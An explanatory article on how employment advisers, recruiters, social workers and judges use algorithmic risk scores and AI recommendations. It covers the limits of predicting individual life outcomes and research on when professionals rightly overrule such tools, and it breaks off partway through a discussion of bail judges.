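# Human judgement and AI recommendations in professions that work with people

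## What does an AI recommendation leave for the professional to decide?

Social workers, employment advisers, recruiters, doctors, teachers and judges increasingly use software that assesses the people they work with. Such a tool may be anything from a statistical formula to a chatbot, and it may produce a number, a ranked list, a proposed action or a page of advice. The professional is the person who advises or decides and who answers for the result. The client is the person the decision is about, such as a jobseeker, patient, pupil or defendant. Tools generally take over only parts of a decision, and officials or software suppliers have usually settled some of those parts before the client arrives.

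Public employment services are a good example, because most already sort their clients with such tools. According to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* (2026), which draws on a 2023 survey, 78% of the services use a profiling tool, which estimates how far a jobseeker is from finding work.

### From past records to a proposed course

An employment adviser opens the file of a new, fictional client, a woman of 54. Her employer dismissed her from a cleaning job, and she has been out of work for more than a year once before. The screen shows a 30% chance that she will find work within six months, puts her in a red group and proposes a course in digital skills. The screen combines features of real systems. VDAB, the employment service of Flanders, estimates each client's chance of finding work within six months and marks anyone below 35% in red. DYPA, the Greek employment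 service, gives its counsellors a list of possible programmes based on the client's score.

The 30% is based on records of other people's age, schooling, occupation and earlier spells out of work, and of what happened to them. VDAB uses more than 400 characteristics. The Dutch service cut 550 candidate items to 20, nearly all of which clients supply in an online questionnaire. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) modelled unemployment in Germany using 553,980 spells of unemployment from 274,515 jobseekers. Even large datasets are missing some data, and more is missing for some groups than for others. According to the OECD's *Proposal for a Digital Tool to Identify Vulnerable Clients Needing Intensive Support* (2026), the Greek registers have education data for 91% of ordinary jobseekers but only 53% of those in "special groups" such as refugees, Roma and homeless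 people.

Somebody has to choose which outcome to predict, and countries choose differently. Australia, Italy and the Netherlands predict unemployment of more than 12 months, while Sweden predicts unemployment of more than 6. Austria predicts entry into unsubsidised work. Estonia also estimates the chance that a client will return to the register.

The choice of measure can change which group appears to need more help. In the OECD's Greek data, former prisoners look slightly better off than ordinary jobseekers when measured by long unemployment, since 19% of their registrations lasted more than a year, against 24% for ordinary jobseekers. But only 19% of former prisoners' registrations led to work within a year, against 42% for ordinary jobseekers. Three-quarters of former prisoners' registrations ended for administrative reasons, which include failing to renew a registration card.

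Analysts fit a model by using records of past cases to work out which characteristics go together with the outcome, and how strongly. Many services use logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each characteristic a weight. VDAB uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree splits past jobseekers repeatedly, for instance by whether they are over 50, until the resulting groups differ clearly in how they fared. The forest then pools the results of all the trees. If the model works as intended, a figure of 30% means that about 30 in every 100 people with records like this client's found work within six months. The figure describes that group and does not show how far it applies to her in particular.

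Some tools contain no fitted model. DYPA's current tool turns about 30 questionnaire answers into a score from 0 to 100, then applies fixed rules. A high score means the person is ready for work. The World Bank has proposed a fitted model for Greece, but DYPA had not decided whether to adopt it at the time of the OECD study.

A score becomes a category only when someone draws a line through it. VDAB draws lines at 35%, 50% and 65%, DYPA at 40, 65 and 85 points. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, set out the logic for a service that wants to reach the people who are worst off. In simplified notation, the tool estimates

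f(x) = Pr(y ≥ t | x),

the probability that a client with record x will have an outcome y, such as months out of work, at or above a threshold t. The service then helps every client for whom f(x) ≥ c. The threshold t expresses a view of what counts as a bad outcome. The cut-off c depends on money. Suppose an office has 1,000 new clients and 150 places on its programme: c is then the score of the 150th riskiest client. If the office finds funds for another 150 places, c falls, and 150 more people count as high-risk although nothing in their lives has changed. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that planners choose the goal, the data and the number of places before any targeting rule exists, and that adding places may do far more good than perfecting the rule.

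### Prediction and recommendation

The 30% is a prediction of what is likely to happen, whereas the digital skills course on the adviser's screen is a recommendation about what to do. Recommending the course requires an estimate of what it would change and a view of which changes are worth having, and the prediction contains neither.

In symbols, the prediction is Pr(work | x). The benefit of the course is

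Pr(work | x, course) − Pr(work | x, no course).

The client with the worst prospects may not be the one who would gain most from a course. For example, a course might raise one client's chance of finding work from 30% to 33% and another's from 55% to 70%. A service with one seat should give it to the second client if it wants as many people as possible in work, but to the first if it wants to prioritise those with the worst prospects. More past records would not settle which of these aims is right.

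Services nonetheless move easily from predicting who is at risk to assuming what will help them. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (2024) objects that nobody has properly argued for treating predictions of long-term unemployment as estimates of how well a programme works. The same paper shows that services can use one kind of score in very different ways. The Flemish employment service has used risk scores to contact people at higher risk first. The paper also discusses an Austrian proposal for such an algorithm, and warns that withholding support from people at high risk could further punish women for having greater care obligations. An action that denies, removes or restricts something the client wants or needs is an adverse decision, and a mistaken score then harms the client more.

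So the past data can show how often people with this woman's record found work, but not whether finding any job within six months is the right goal for her, whether the cutoff should be 35%, or whether a course is the right response to being below it.

### Four kinds of tool

Counsellors in Estonia use a tool called OTT, which shows a client's estimated probability of moving into work and the factors that raise or lower it, such as good digital skills or few vacancies in the client's occupation. This is more useful to an adviser than a risk score alone, but some factors that improve the prediction, such as age, are ones nobody can change.

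Rankings and filters, which compare clients with one another, are common in recruitment. Unlike a risk score, an applicant's rank depends on who else applied. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026). It notes that hiring managers are gaining access to tools that score CVs and written applications, predict whether a candidate will succeed in the selection process, or assess candidates through games and psychometric tests.

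Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write in ordinary language. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, the regulator Social Work England's summary of 2025 research, reports that virtual assistants and chatbots were among the most common AI tools. Of the 155 social workers who answered a survey, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without such direction. The sample is small, but it shows that some social workers use AI in ways their employers have not planned. When a social worker asks an LLM about a family, there is usually no agreed outcome to predict and no recorded cut-off. The answer may mix a guess about what will happen with advice on what to do, and the social worker has to separate the two.

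AI-written notes and summaries are the least noticeable kind. Social Work England's list also includes transcription software and tools that generate case records. These tools don't necessarily recommend anything, but a summary of a home visit determines which parts of the conversation enter the file, and the next professional may know the family only from the file.

### Degrees of automation

Tools of the same kind can influence a decision to different degrees. An article in the trade magazine Chief Talent Officer sets out four degrees of influence, which its author describes as a management framework and "not a validated instrument". The framework is still useful, and it fits employment services as well as recruitment.

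| Degree | What the tool does | Employment service | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Helps a person do the work | Drafts the note of an interview | Drafts a job description |
| Inform | Supplies analysis for a person to weigh | Displays a probability and its main factors, as in Estonia | Supplies labour-market data for a role |
| Recommend | Proposes an action or a ranking | Suggests a category that a counsellor confirms or changes, as in Greece | Proposes a shortlist |
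| Determine | Produces a result that takes effect unless someone steps in | Issues an automated action plan to the most job-ready clients, as in Greece | Rejects applicants automatically |

Greece appears twice because one service can use the same profiling results at two different degrees. A counsellor first reviews the suggested category in a meeting. Clients in the most job-ready group then receive an automated plan instead of the counselling sessions others have, which gives counsellors more time for people in greater difficulty. This makes sense if the group really is job-ready, but in the OECD's data about 20% of the clients in it were still out of work after a year.

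*Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits in the United States, distinguishes three roles for a person in a single decision (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025). The person may review a finished output and keep or change it, use the output as one aid to their own decision, or supply information to a system that makes the final decision. All three roles put a human "in the loop", but only someone in the second has to form their own judgement.

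Organisations also drift along the scale. Chief Talent Officer describes a screening tool that starts by summarising CVs and then ranks them. Because there are too many to review, someone sets a cut-off so that recruiters see only the top quarter. Later, the cut-off begins to trigger rejection emails. The tool has gone from assisting to determining through a series of settings, and nobody approved the overall change.

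### A filter before the human choice

The same article gives an example in which 600 people apply for a job. Software ranks them by apparent fit and drops 450 as poor matches before the hiring manager sees anything. The manager then reads the other 150 files, invites eight people to interview and offers one of them the job.

The manager officially made the decision and did choose the person who got the job, but the tool rejected most of the other applicants. Of the 599 people who did not get the offer, the tool turned down 450, about three-quarters, while the manager turned down 142 after reading their files and seven after interviewing them. The manager can reject a weak candidate the tool lets through, but can't catch the mistake when the tool removes a strong one, because the manager never sees that file.

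Most employers regard their recruitment tools as decision support, according to *Algorithms in the hiring room*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's commentary on findings by the regulator, the ICO. The ICO concluded, however, that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions, a term with a legal definition and legal consequences. It spoke to employers who volunteered and did not audit them, so its evidence cannot show what share of all employers do this.

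A filter can also work without rejecting anyone. VDAB's counsellors give priority to clients in the red group and to those with too little data for a score, and they support the other groups as capacity allows. A client in the green group who never hears from a counsellor has no refusal to appeal against. The adviser meeting the 54-year-old client is deciding about someone who has already passed through the filter.

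### Discretion

The adviser keeps discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule or a recommendation in a particular case. An override is a use of that discretion to depart from the tool's recommendation. Many employment services apply rules or a statistical model and let caseworkers adjust the result, as the OECD describes. An older approach, which *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) calls case worker-based profiling, relies heavily on the caseworker's expertise to decide whether, when and how a jobseeker needs help.

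Professionals who work with people have discretion partly because whoever writes a rule cannot foresee every case it will apply to. The client might mention that a former supervisor has promised her work from next month, or it might emerge half an hour into the conversation that she reads with great difficulty and has hidden it for years. Neither fact is in her record. The job offer would make the digital skills course pointless, and the reading difficulty would probably make it the wrong course. Facts that the professional has and the tool lacks are called private information. In *Risk Scores for Long-Term Unemployment and the Assignment to Job Search Counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) found signs that counsellors in Flanders have private information relevant to clients' prospects.

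Even with complete data, someone has to hear what the client wants, which may differ from what the service wants for her, and decide how much weight to give it. She may prefer a part-time job close to home to the quicker placement that the chosen outcome measure would count as success. Someone also has to explain the decision to her and answer for the result. Social Work England reports that when AI is used, it is not always clear whether responsibility for a tool's output sits with the social worker, the line manager or the people who made the software.

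Discretion allows two advisers to treat identical clients differently, and one of them may do so out of prejudice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that agencies give this as one reason for buying algorithmic systems, along with lower costs and faster work. The freedom to depart from a recommendation is also of little use to professionals who are subject to automation bias, the tendency to favour a tool's output over contrary evidence, or who have no time to use that freedom. In May 2024, Greek counsellors had an average of 665 clients each.

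## How well can patterns in data predict one person's life?

A counsellor with 665 clients has good reason to depend on a score if it is reliable for individual people. Researchers have tested how reliable such predictions can be by giving specialists detailed records of people's lives and asking them to predict later outcomes that had been withheld. Most of these tests were done outside employment services, but they used the same methods as the tools that advisers use.

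### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, tested the children's vocabulary and reading, and visited their homes. By the time the children were nine, the dataset held 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

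The organisers chose six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. Teams received these outcomes for half of the families, used them to build models, and predicted the outcomes for the other half. 160 teams submitted valid entries.

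The organisers scored each entry with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what happened to family i, ŷᵢ is the team's prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome among the families the teams could see. The fraction compares the team's squared errors with the squared errors from predicting ȳ for every family. A perfect entry scores 1, and an entry that does only as well as predicting ȳ scores 0.

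The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² is based on squared errors, a score of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and a score of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%.

Salganik and colleagues also had an expert pick four variables for a simple formula: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The best entries were only somewhat better than this formula, and many others were worse. Although the teams used very different techniques, their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were large for families who experienced the event and small for those who did not. The models therefore did worst on the evicted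 families, whom a housing service would most want to find in advance.

### Hundreds of outcomes instead of six

The six outcomes might not have been representative. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from health and friendships to household finances. Their paper, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, describes an automated procedure that drew on over 15,000 variables and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They picked the best model using one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a model that had done well by chance would not look better than it was.

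The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

Some outcomes were far more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But little of this accuracy depended on elaborate models. Cantrell and colleagues compared each one with a formula that used a single variable, and the median gain in R² was 0.01. For household income, the single-variable formula did exactly as well as the winning model. For height, the single variable was the child's sex, which gave an R² of 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine, the formula matched the winning model.

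Many of the well-predicted outcomes are traits or circumstances that tend to persist. Tall nine-year-olds usually become tall teenagers, and a diagnosis of asthma (0.46) stays in the record. A forecast that little will change is often right. But advisers and social workers often need to know when things will change, such as when a long spell without work will end or a stable family will get into trouble.

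These results support Salganik and colleagues' earlier recommendation that policymakers check whether a complex model beats a simple one, or an expert, before paying for it. They don't show that VDAB, the Flemish employment service, is wasting its effort by using more than 400 characteristics, because Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge that complex models may gain more in large government datasets than in a survey.

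The 2026 figures are provisional because they come from half of the sample (2,121 families), and the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check. The task was in one way harder than most that services face, because it involved predicting six years ahead, while deployed tools often predict only weeks or months ahead. But it was easier in that the models learned from children of the same age in the same years as the children they were tested on. An employment service has to apply patterns from past clients to a labour market that has since changed.

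### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that tested whether small samples are the main obstacle to prediction by using data on a whole country. From information up to the end of 2020, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023.

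The competition had two datasets. One came from government registers of population, taxes, education, employment, benefits and housing, most of which go back to the mid-1990s. It covered nearly 5.9 million people, and the teams could train their models on about 4 million of them. The other was a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people, but it included questions on health, values, personality, relationships and plans for children.

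The organisers' main measure, the F1 score, combines two percentages. Precision is the share of people the model flagged who did have a child. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model flagged. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so a model can score well only if both are high.

| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 15% | 22% |
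| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a simple demographic formula | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Both models predicted much better than a formula based on facts such as age, education, partnership and existing children. Still, each missed about a third of the people who had a child, and nearly half of the people the register model predicted would have a child did not.

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because the survey had a higher share of new parents, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, with a margin of error wide enough to include the register model's 0.59. They also ran both models on the same group of survey respondents, and the register model made larger errors, even though it was trained on four million records and the survey model on fewer than a thousand.

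The survey's strength came largely from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A formula using only those answers scored 0.64, and just 38% of the submitted survey models beat it. When the researchers retrained two of the leading models without those answers, the models performed substantially worse.

### What such accuracy means for one jobseeker

Suppose 1,000 people register at an employment office and 200 of them will become long-term unemployed. The office's tool flags 200 people as high risk, and 100 of those become long-term unemployed.

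| | Long-term unemployed | Finds work sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Half of the jobseeker tool's flags are wrong, and it misses half of the people the office wanted to find. These numbers are invented, but they are fair to the tool. Among 1,000 people like those in the Dutch registers, the best model would flag about 175, 96 of them correctly, and miss another 54. The jobseeker tool would have an R² of about 0.14 if it gave each flagged client a risk of 50% and everyone else 12.5%. No team came close to that score for eviction or layoff.

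Such a tool can be useful, even though any one flagged client is as likely to avoid long unemployment as to experience it. If counsellors phoned 200 clients at random, they would reach about 40 of those heading for long unemployment. If they phoned the 200 flagged clients, they would reach 100, and each mistake would mean an unnecessary phone call. But if the office refused intensive support to everyone without a flag, it would turn away 100 people who were going to need it.

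The base rate is how common an outcome is in the whole group, here 20%. A claim about accuracy means very little without it. The tool in the example classifies 800 of the 1,000 clients correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise 80% accuracy, but a tool that flagged nobody would be just as accurate.

The base rate also affects how far an adviser should trust a flag. Suppose the same tool is used in a region where only 50 in 1,000 clients become long-term unemployed. If it still catches half of them and wrongly flags one in eight of the others, it will flag about 144 people, of whom 25 will become long-term unemployed. The share of correct flags falls from 50% to 17%, although the tool is as good as before at telling the two groups apart.

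Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual frequencies. If the tool assigns each flagged client a 50% risk of long-term unemployment, and half of them do become long-term unemployed, it is perfectly calibrated for that group. A tool that assigns all 1,000 clients a 20% risk is also perfectly calibrated if 200 of them become long-term unemployed, but it is useless for choosing between them.

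A calibrated figure can also change when the office learns more about a client. Suppose it asks the 200 flagged clients whether they have a job offer, and 100 do. Of the 100 with an offer, 20 become long-term unemployed, compared with 80 of the 100 without one. The old score of 50% was well calibrated, and so are the new scores of 20% and 80%. The same client can have two correct probabilities, depending on what the office knows about her.

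The same applies to the 54-year-old former cleaner and her 30% chance of finding work within six months. Even if the tool is well calibrated, the adviser cannot tell whether she will be among the 30 in every 100 who find work. Whether it is right to judge her by other people's records is a moral question that better calibration would not answer.

### Two kinds of error

Why are the models wrong so often? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide prediction error into two parts. In simplified notation, where X is a person's record, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction,

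E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The second is learning error, which is the average squared gap between the model's prediction for a person and the true average outcome for people with the same record.

If 30 of 100 clients with the same record as the former cleaner find work, a perfect model predicts 30% for all of them. Its learning error is zero, but each client either finds work or doesn't, so its average squared error is still 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A worse model that predicts 40% has a learning error of 0.1² = 0.01 and a total error of 0.22, so perfecting it would remove less than 5% of its error. The correction could still matter a great deal to the former cleaner, because VDAB's cutoff for the red group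 is 35% and the ten-point mistake would move her out of that group.

More data can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding facts can reduce irreducible error, because clients who looked identical may now look different. But it can increase learning error, because each combination of facts becomes rarer and the model has fewer examples to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues point out that 12,942 yes-or-no variables would allow 2^12,942 possible records, more than the number of atoms in the universe. They saw no sign that experts know enough about the course of people's lives to say which few variables would be sufficient.

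The word "irreducible" is a little misleading, because it means only that no better model can remove the error while the outcome and the recorded facts stay the same. If the office starts asking about job offers, some of the error disappears.

### What the data missed

To find out what caused the errors, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 families from the Fragile Families study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the Challenge's most accurate model had predicted. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer a family towards a convenient explanation.

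Some of the causes happened after the survey data ended at age nine. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled early childhood, with married parents in stable jobs. Then her father died, and she eventually dropped out of high school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well, working upstairs where his parents could see him. In the term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother stopped letting him work in the basement.

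The survey had not recorded other facts about Lola's life that were already true by age nine. Her mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour looked after Lola while she got ready for school. Her grandparents gave her health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. The model predicted 3.04 for Lola, and she got 3.75.

In Hennessey's case, the survey included the right question but too few possible answers. At nine, she said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the four options. In the interview, she described physical fights with her mother, who sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model could not distinguish her from a child with a somewhat distant mother. It predicted 2.71, and she got 1.25.

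These stories are plausible, but they don't prove what caused the grades. Families can usually explain a surprising result afterwards, and other children may have lost a father and done well at school. The researchers also didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions. Lola's case needed a question about neighbours, and another boy's needed one about his landlord, who had built him a home gym.

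A good social worker might have learned about Lola's neighbour or Hennessey's fights by talking to them, though professionals may not put such knowledge to good use. But nobody who met Bella or Charles at nine could have known about the death or the basement, because these came later. Professionals can learn about later events by checking again. A score from the day a client registered becomes less informative as her life changes, but an adviser who meets her three months later can ask what has happened since.

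### Are lives unpredictable, or only poorly measured?

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, warn against concluding from the Challenge that lives are inherently unpredictable. Poor scores could also come from weak models, too few families, or facts that were missing or badly measured. Weak models are not a very convincing explanation, since 160 teams took part. The other two are harder to dismiss, because the dataset had three times as many variables as families and the interviews turned up facts that it lacked. The children were also at a volatile age, and their families were poorer and faced more uncertainty than most.

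Some outcomes appear more predictable in other settings. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite research that predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with an R² of 0.53, although total income and employment status remained hard to predict. They also cite high accuracy in predicting which students will drop out. But in studies of reoffending, individual mortality and long-term unemployment, they find that predictions were only slightly better than chance, as in the Challenge. They conclude that predictions from the data typically available will very likely be poor overall, especially for young and marginalised people. This conclusion is narrower than a claim about human life in general, but many clients of social and employment services are young or marginalised.

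The birth study gives a rare estimate of how much of the error is due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership and a fixed intention determined whether people tried for a child. When they conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth and whether contraception failed then depended on biological chance. A model given all three characteristics reached an F1 of 0.88 to 0.96 for the register data, depending on how many births the researchers attributed to failed contraception, and 0.86 to 0.94 for the survey data.

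The real models scored 0.59 and 0.76, well below these ceilings. The objection is therefore sound, because chance in conception and pregnancy cannot explain most of the models' errors. The rest may come from poor data and methods, or from other kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as losing a job or meeting a partner.

However, more data of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap. The register model improved little once it had data on about 100,000 people. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, and combining the leading models did not help. Combining different kinds of information improved the predictions. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the survey model, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with both kinds of data.

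This suggests that a service wanting better predictions should consider asking its clients about their plans before it buys another database. Asking may help less with predicting employment than births, since a jobseeker who plans to start work still needs an employer to hire her.

The Danish model life2vec, often cited as evidence that richer data can make lives predictable, uses register entries on health, work and income for about 6 million people, which its developers turned into sequences resembling sentences. SODAS, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, reports in *Processing a life like a language helps predict future personal events* that the model predicted mortality 17% better than other advanced algorithms. Freiesleben and Zezulka put its accuracy at only about 78%. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, Christina Silcox, a digital health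 researcher at Duke University, said that she wouldn't place much trust in its predictions for individuals. She saw this as a limitation of the whole field rather than a fault in the team's methods.

### Language models and case notes

Large language models might make better predictions because they can use written notes directly. A social worker may mention the neighbour who gets a child ready for school, or describe what "not very close" means in a particular home. A conventional model cannot use those details until someone turns them into variables.

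The closest tests so far give language models structured records rewritten as text. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used data from a German survey that has followed people for decades. They put each life event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, into words. They then trained an existing language model further on the histories of about 65,000 people and had it predict the next event. It predicted the type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional model. It got both the type and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%.

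The large improvement in timing is evidence against any claim that prediction has reached its limit, but the model still got the type of event or the age wrong in almost two-thirds of cases. Its task was to predict which event comes next in a life history, whereas an adviser needs to predict whether a particular client will have a job in six months.

Results from the Netherlands are less favourable to language models. Satish, Hafner and colleagues wrote text summaries of 6 million people's lives from the population registers and trained a language model called Cruijff to predict births (*Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, 2026). It beat a simple demographic formula, but it improved when the researchers added a conventional model's predictions to the summaries. This suggests it had missed some of what the conventional model found in the same registers. In the birth competition,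 a language model trained on register data scored 0.57, slightly below the best conventional model's 0.59.

None of these three studies gave a model real case notes, so they cannot show how much notes would improve predictions. Notes could reduce irreducible error where they contain relevant facts that the database lacks, and a stronger language model might reduce learning error by making better use of them. But no notes from Bella's childhood could have mentioned her father's later death. The quality of notes also depends on who writes them. A counsellor with 665 clients may write only two lines. A colleague's bad impression of a client may go into the file and lead the model to produce a high risk score, which the next reader could mistake for independent evidence.

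In a direct test, researchers would give the same model the structured records of a group of clients, first without their case notes and then with them. The notes would have to predate the outcome, and the clients would have to be more recent than those the model learned from. The researchers could then count how many wrong flags and missed clients the notes prevented.

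## When professionals overrule a tool, are they usually right?

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts in their head, while in statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines them. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that had compared the two, on questions such as who would do well at college or reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

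Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies on health and behaviour that compared professionals' predictions with those of formulas, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the professionals were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Professionals did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the client gives them the advantage.

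### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule the formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with 90%. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it may not include any.

A broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. Professionals' reasons for overruling a formula are seldom that good. A therapist may infer from a patient's manner that he is hiding anger, and predict from this that he will drop out of treatment. Either inference could be wrong. Meehl therefore thought that some exceptions are real but that professionals see exceptions too often. In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued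 that clinicians who are free to correct a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Even a true and relevant fact may not justify an override. Suppose the professor has a cold instead, and colds lower the chance of a cinema trip from 90% to 70%. The best guess is still that he will go. If there are only two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a professional should override the tool only when

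Pr(tool is wrong | x, v) > ½,

where x is the client's record and v is the professional's private information. If a tool is right in 80% of cases, someone who overrides it at random will be wrong in 80% of those overrides. The professional has to find the cases where the tool is much less reliable than usual. The threshold changes when one mistake is worse than the other. A social worker may be right to investigate a family even if the chance of serious harm to a child is only 20%.

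The older studies mostly compared a professional working alone with a formula working alone. A professional who can overrule a tool's recommendation could in principle do better than either, by following the tool in ordinary cases and overruling it in unusual ones where they have relevant information that the tool lacks. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to look at what happened after professionals overruled the tool.

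### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The researchers could not reveal the exact job but compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. Applicants answered online questions about their technical skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate applicants green (high potential, 48% of applicants), yellow (moderate potential, 32%) or red (the lowest rating, 20%). The firms encouraged their recruiting managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

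The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training, so early departures were expensive. Among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, which let the researchers compare hiring with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

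Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They then calculated

exception rate = exceptions made / largest number of exceptions possible.

Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Four greens are left without a job, so the yellow hire counts as four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have passed over all six greens each time, for a maximum of 18 exceptions. The manager's exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average in the study. Dividing by the maximum keeps a manager's rate from being high or low simply because of how many greens applied.

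A high exception rate could be a sign of good judgement or bad. In the researchers' model, a manager values applicant i at

Uᵢ = (1 − k)aᵢ + kbᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the applicant's value to the firm, and bᵢ is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a false impression of talent. The weight k runs from 0 to 1. A manager with k = 0 and good private information will make many exceptions and hire better workers as a result, while a manager with a high k will also make many exceptions but hire worse workers. If the managers who make the most exceptions hire the worst workers, private information cannot fully explain the exceptions.

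After the test was in place, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location, allowing for the month of hiring, the type of position and the applicants' test scores. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is weaker because they had no record of job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow, the hire counts as an exception even though the manager didn't choose to make one. The greens in a particular group of applicants may also have been weaker than their colour suggested, in ways that only the manager could notice. The researchers' controls reduce these problems but don't remove them, because managers weren't randomly assigned more or less discretion.

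The finding is also about managers rather than individual decisions, and a manager who makes many exceptions may still be right about some of them. So the study is better support for limiting how often managers can overrule the test than for banning overrides completely.

### Bail judges and the people they release

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law there lets the judge consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested for a new crime.

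The court's tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, converts them into risk scores from 1 to 6, and recommends release or detention. Judges overruled 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Some overrides reflect only how strict the judge is. A lenient judge may agree with the tool about who is riskiest and simply want to release more people. To separate strictness from accuracy, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores instead. In simplified notation,

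Δ = M(judge) − M(tool),

where each M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. If Δ is above zero, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

We can count M(judge) but not M(tool), because some of the people the tool would have released were in jail, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them.

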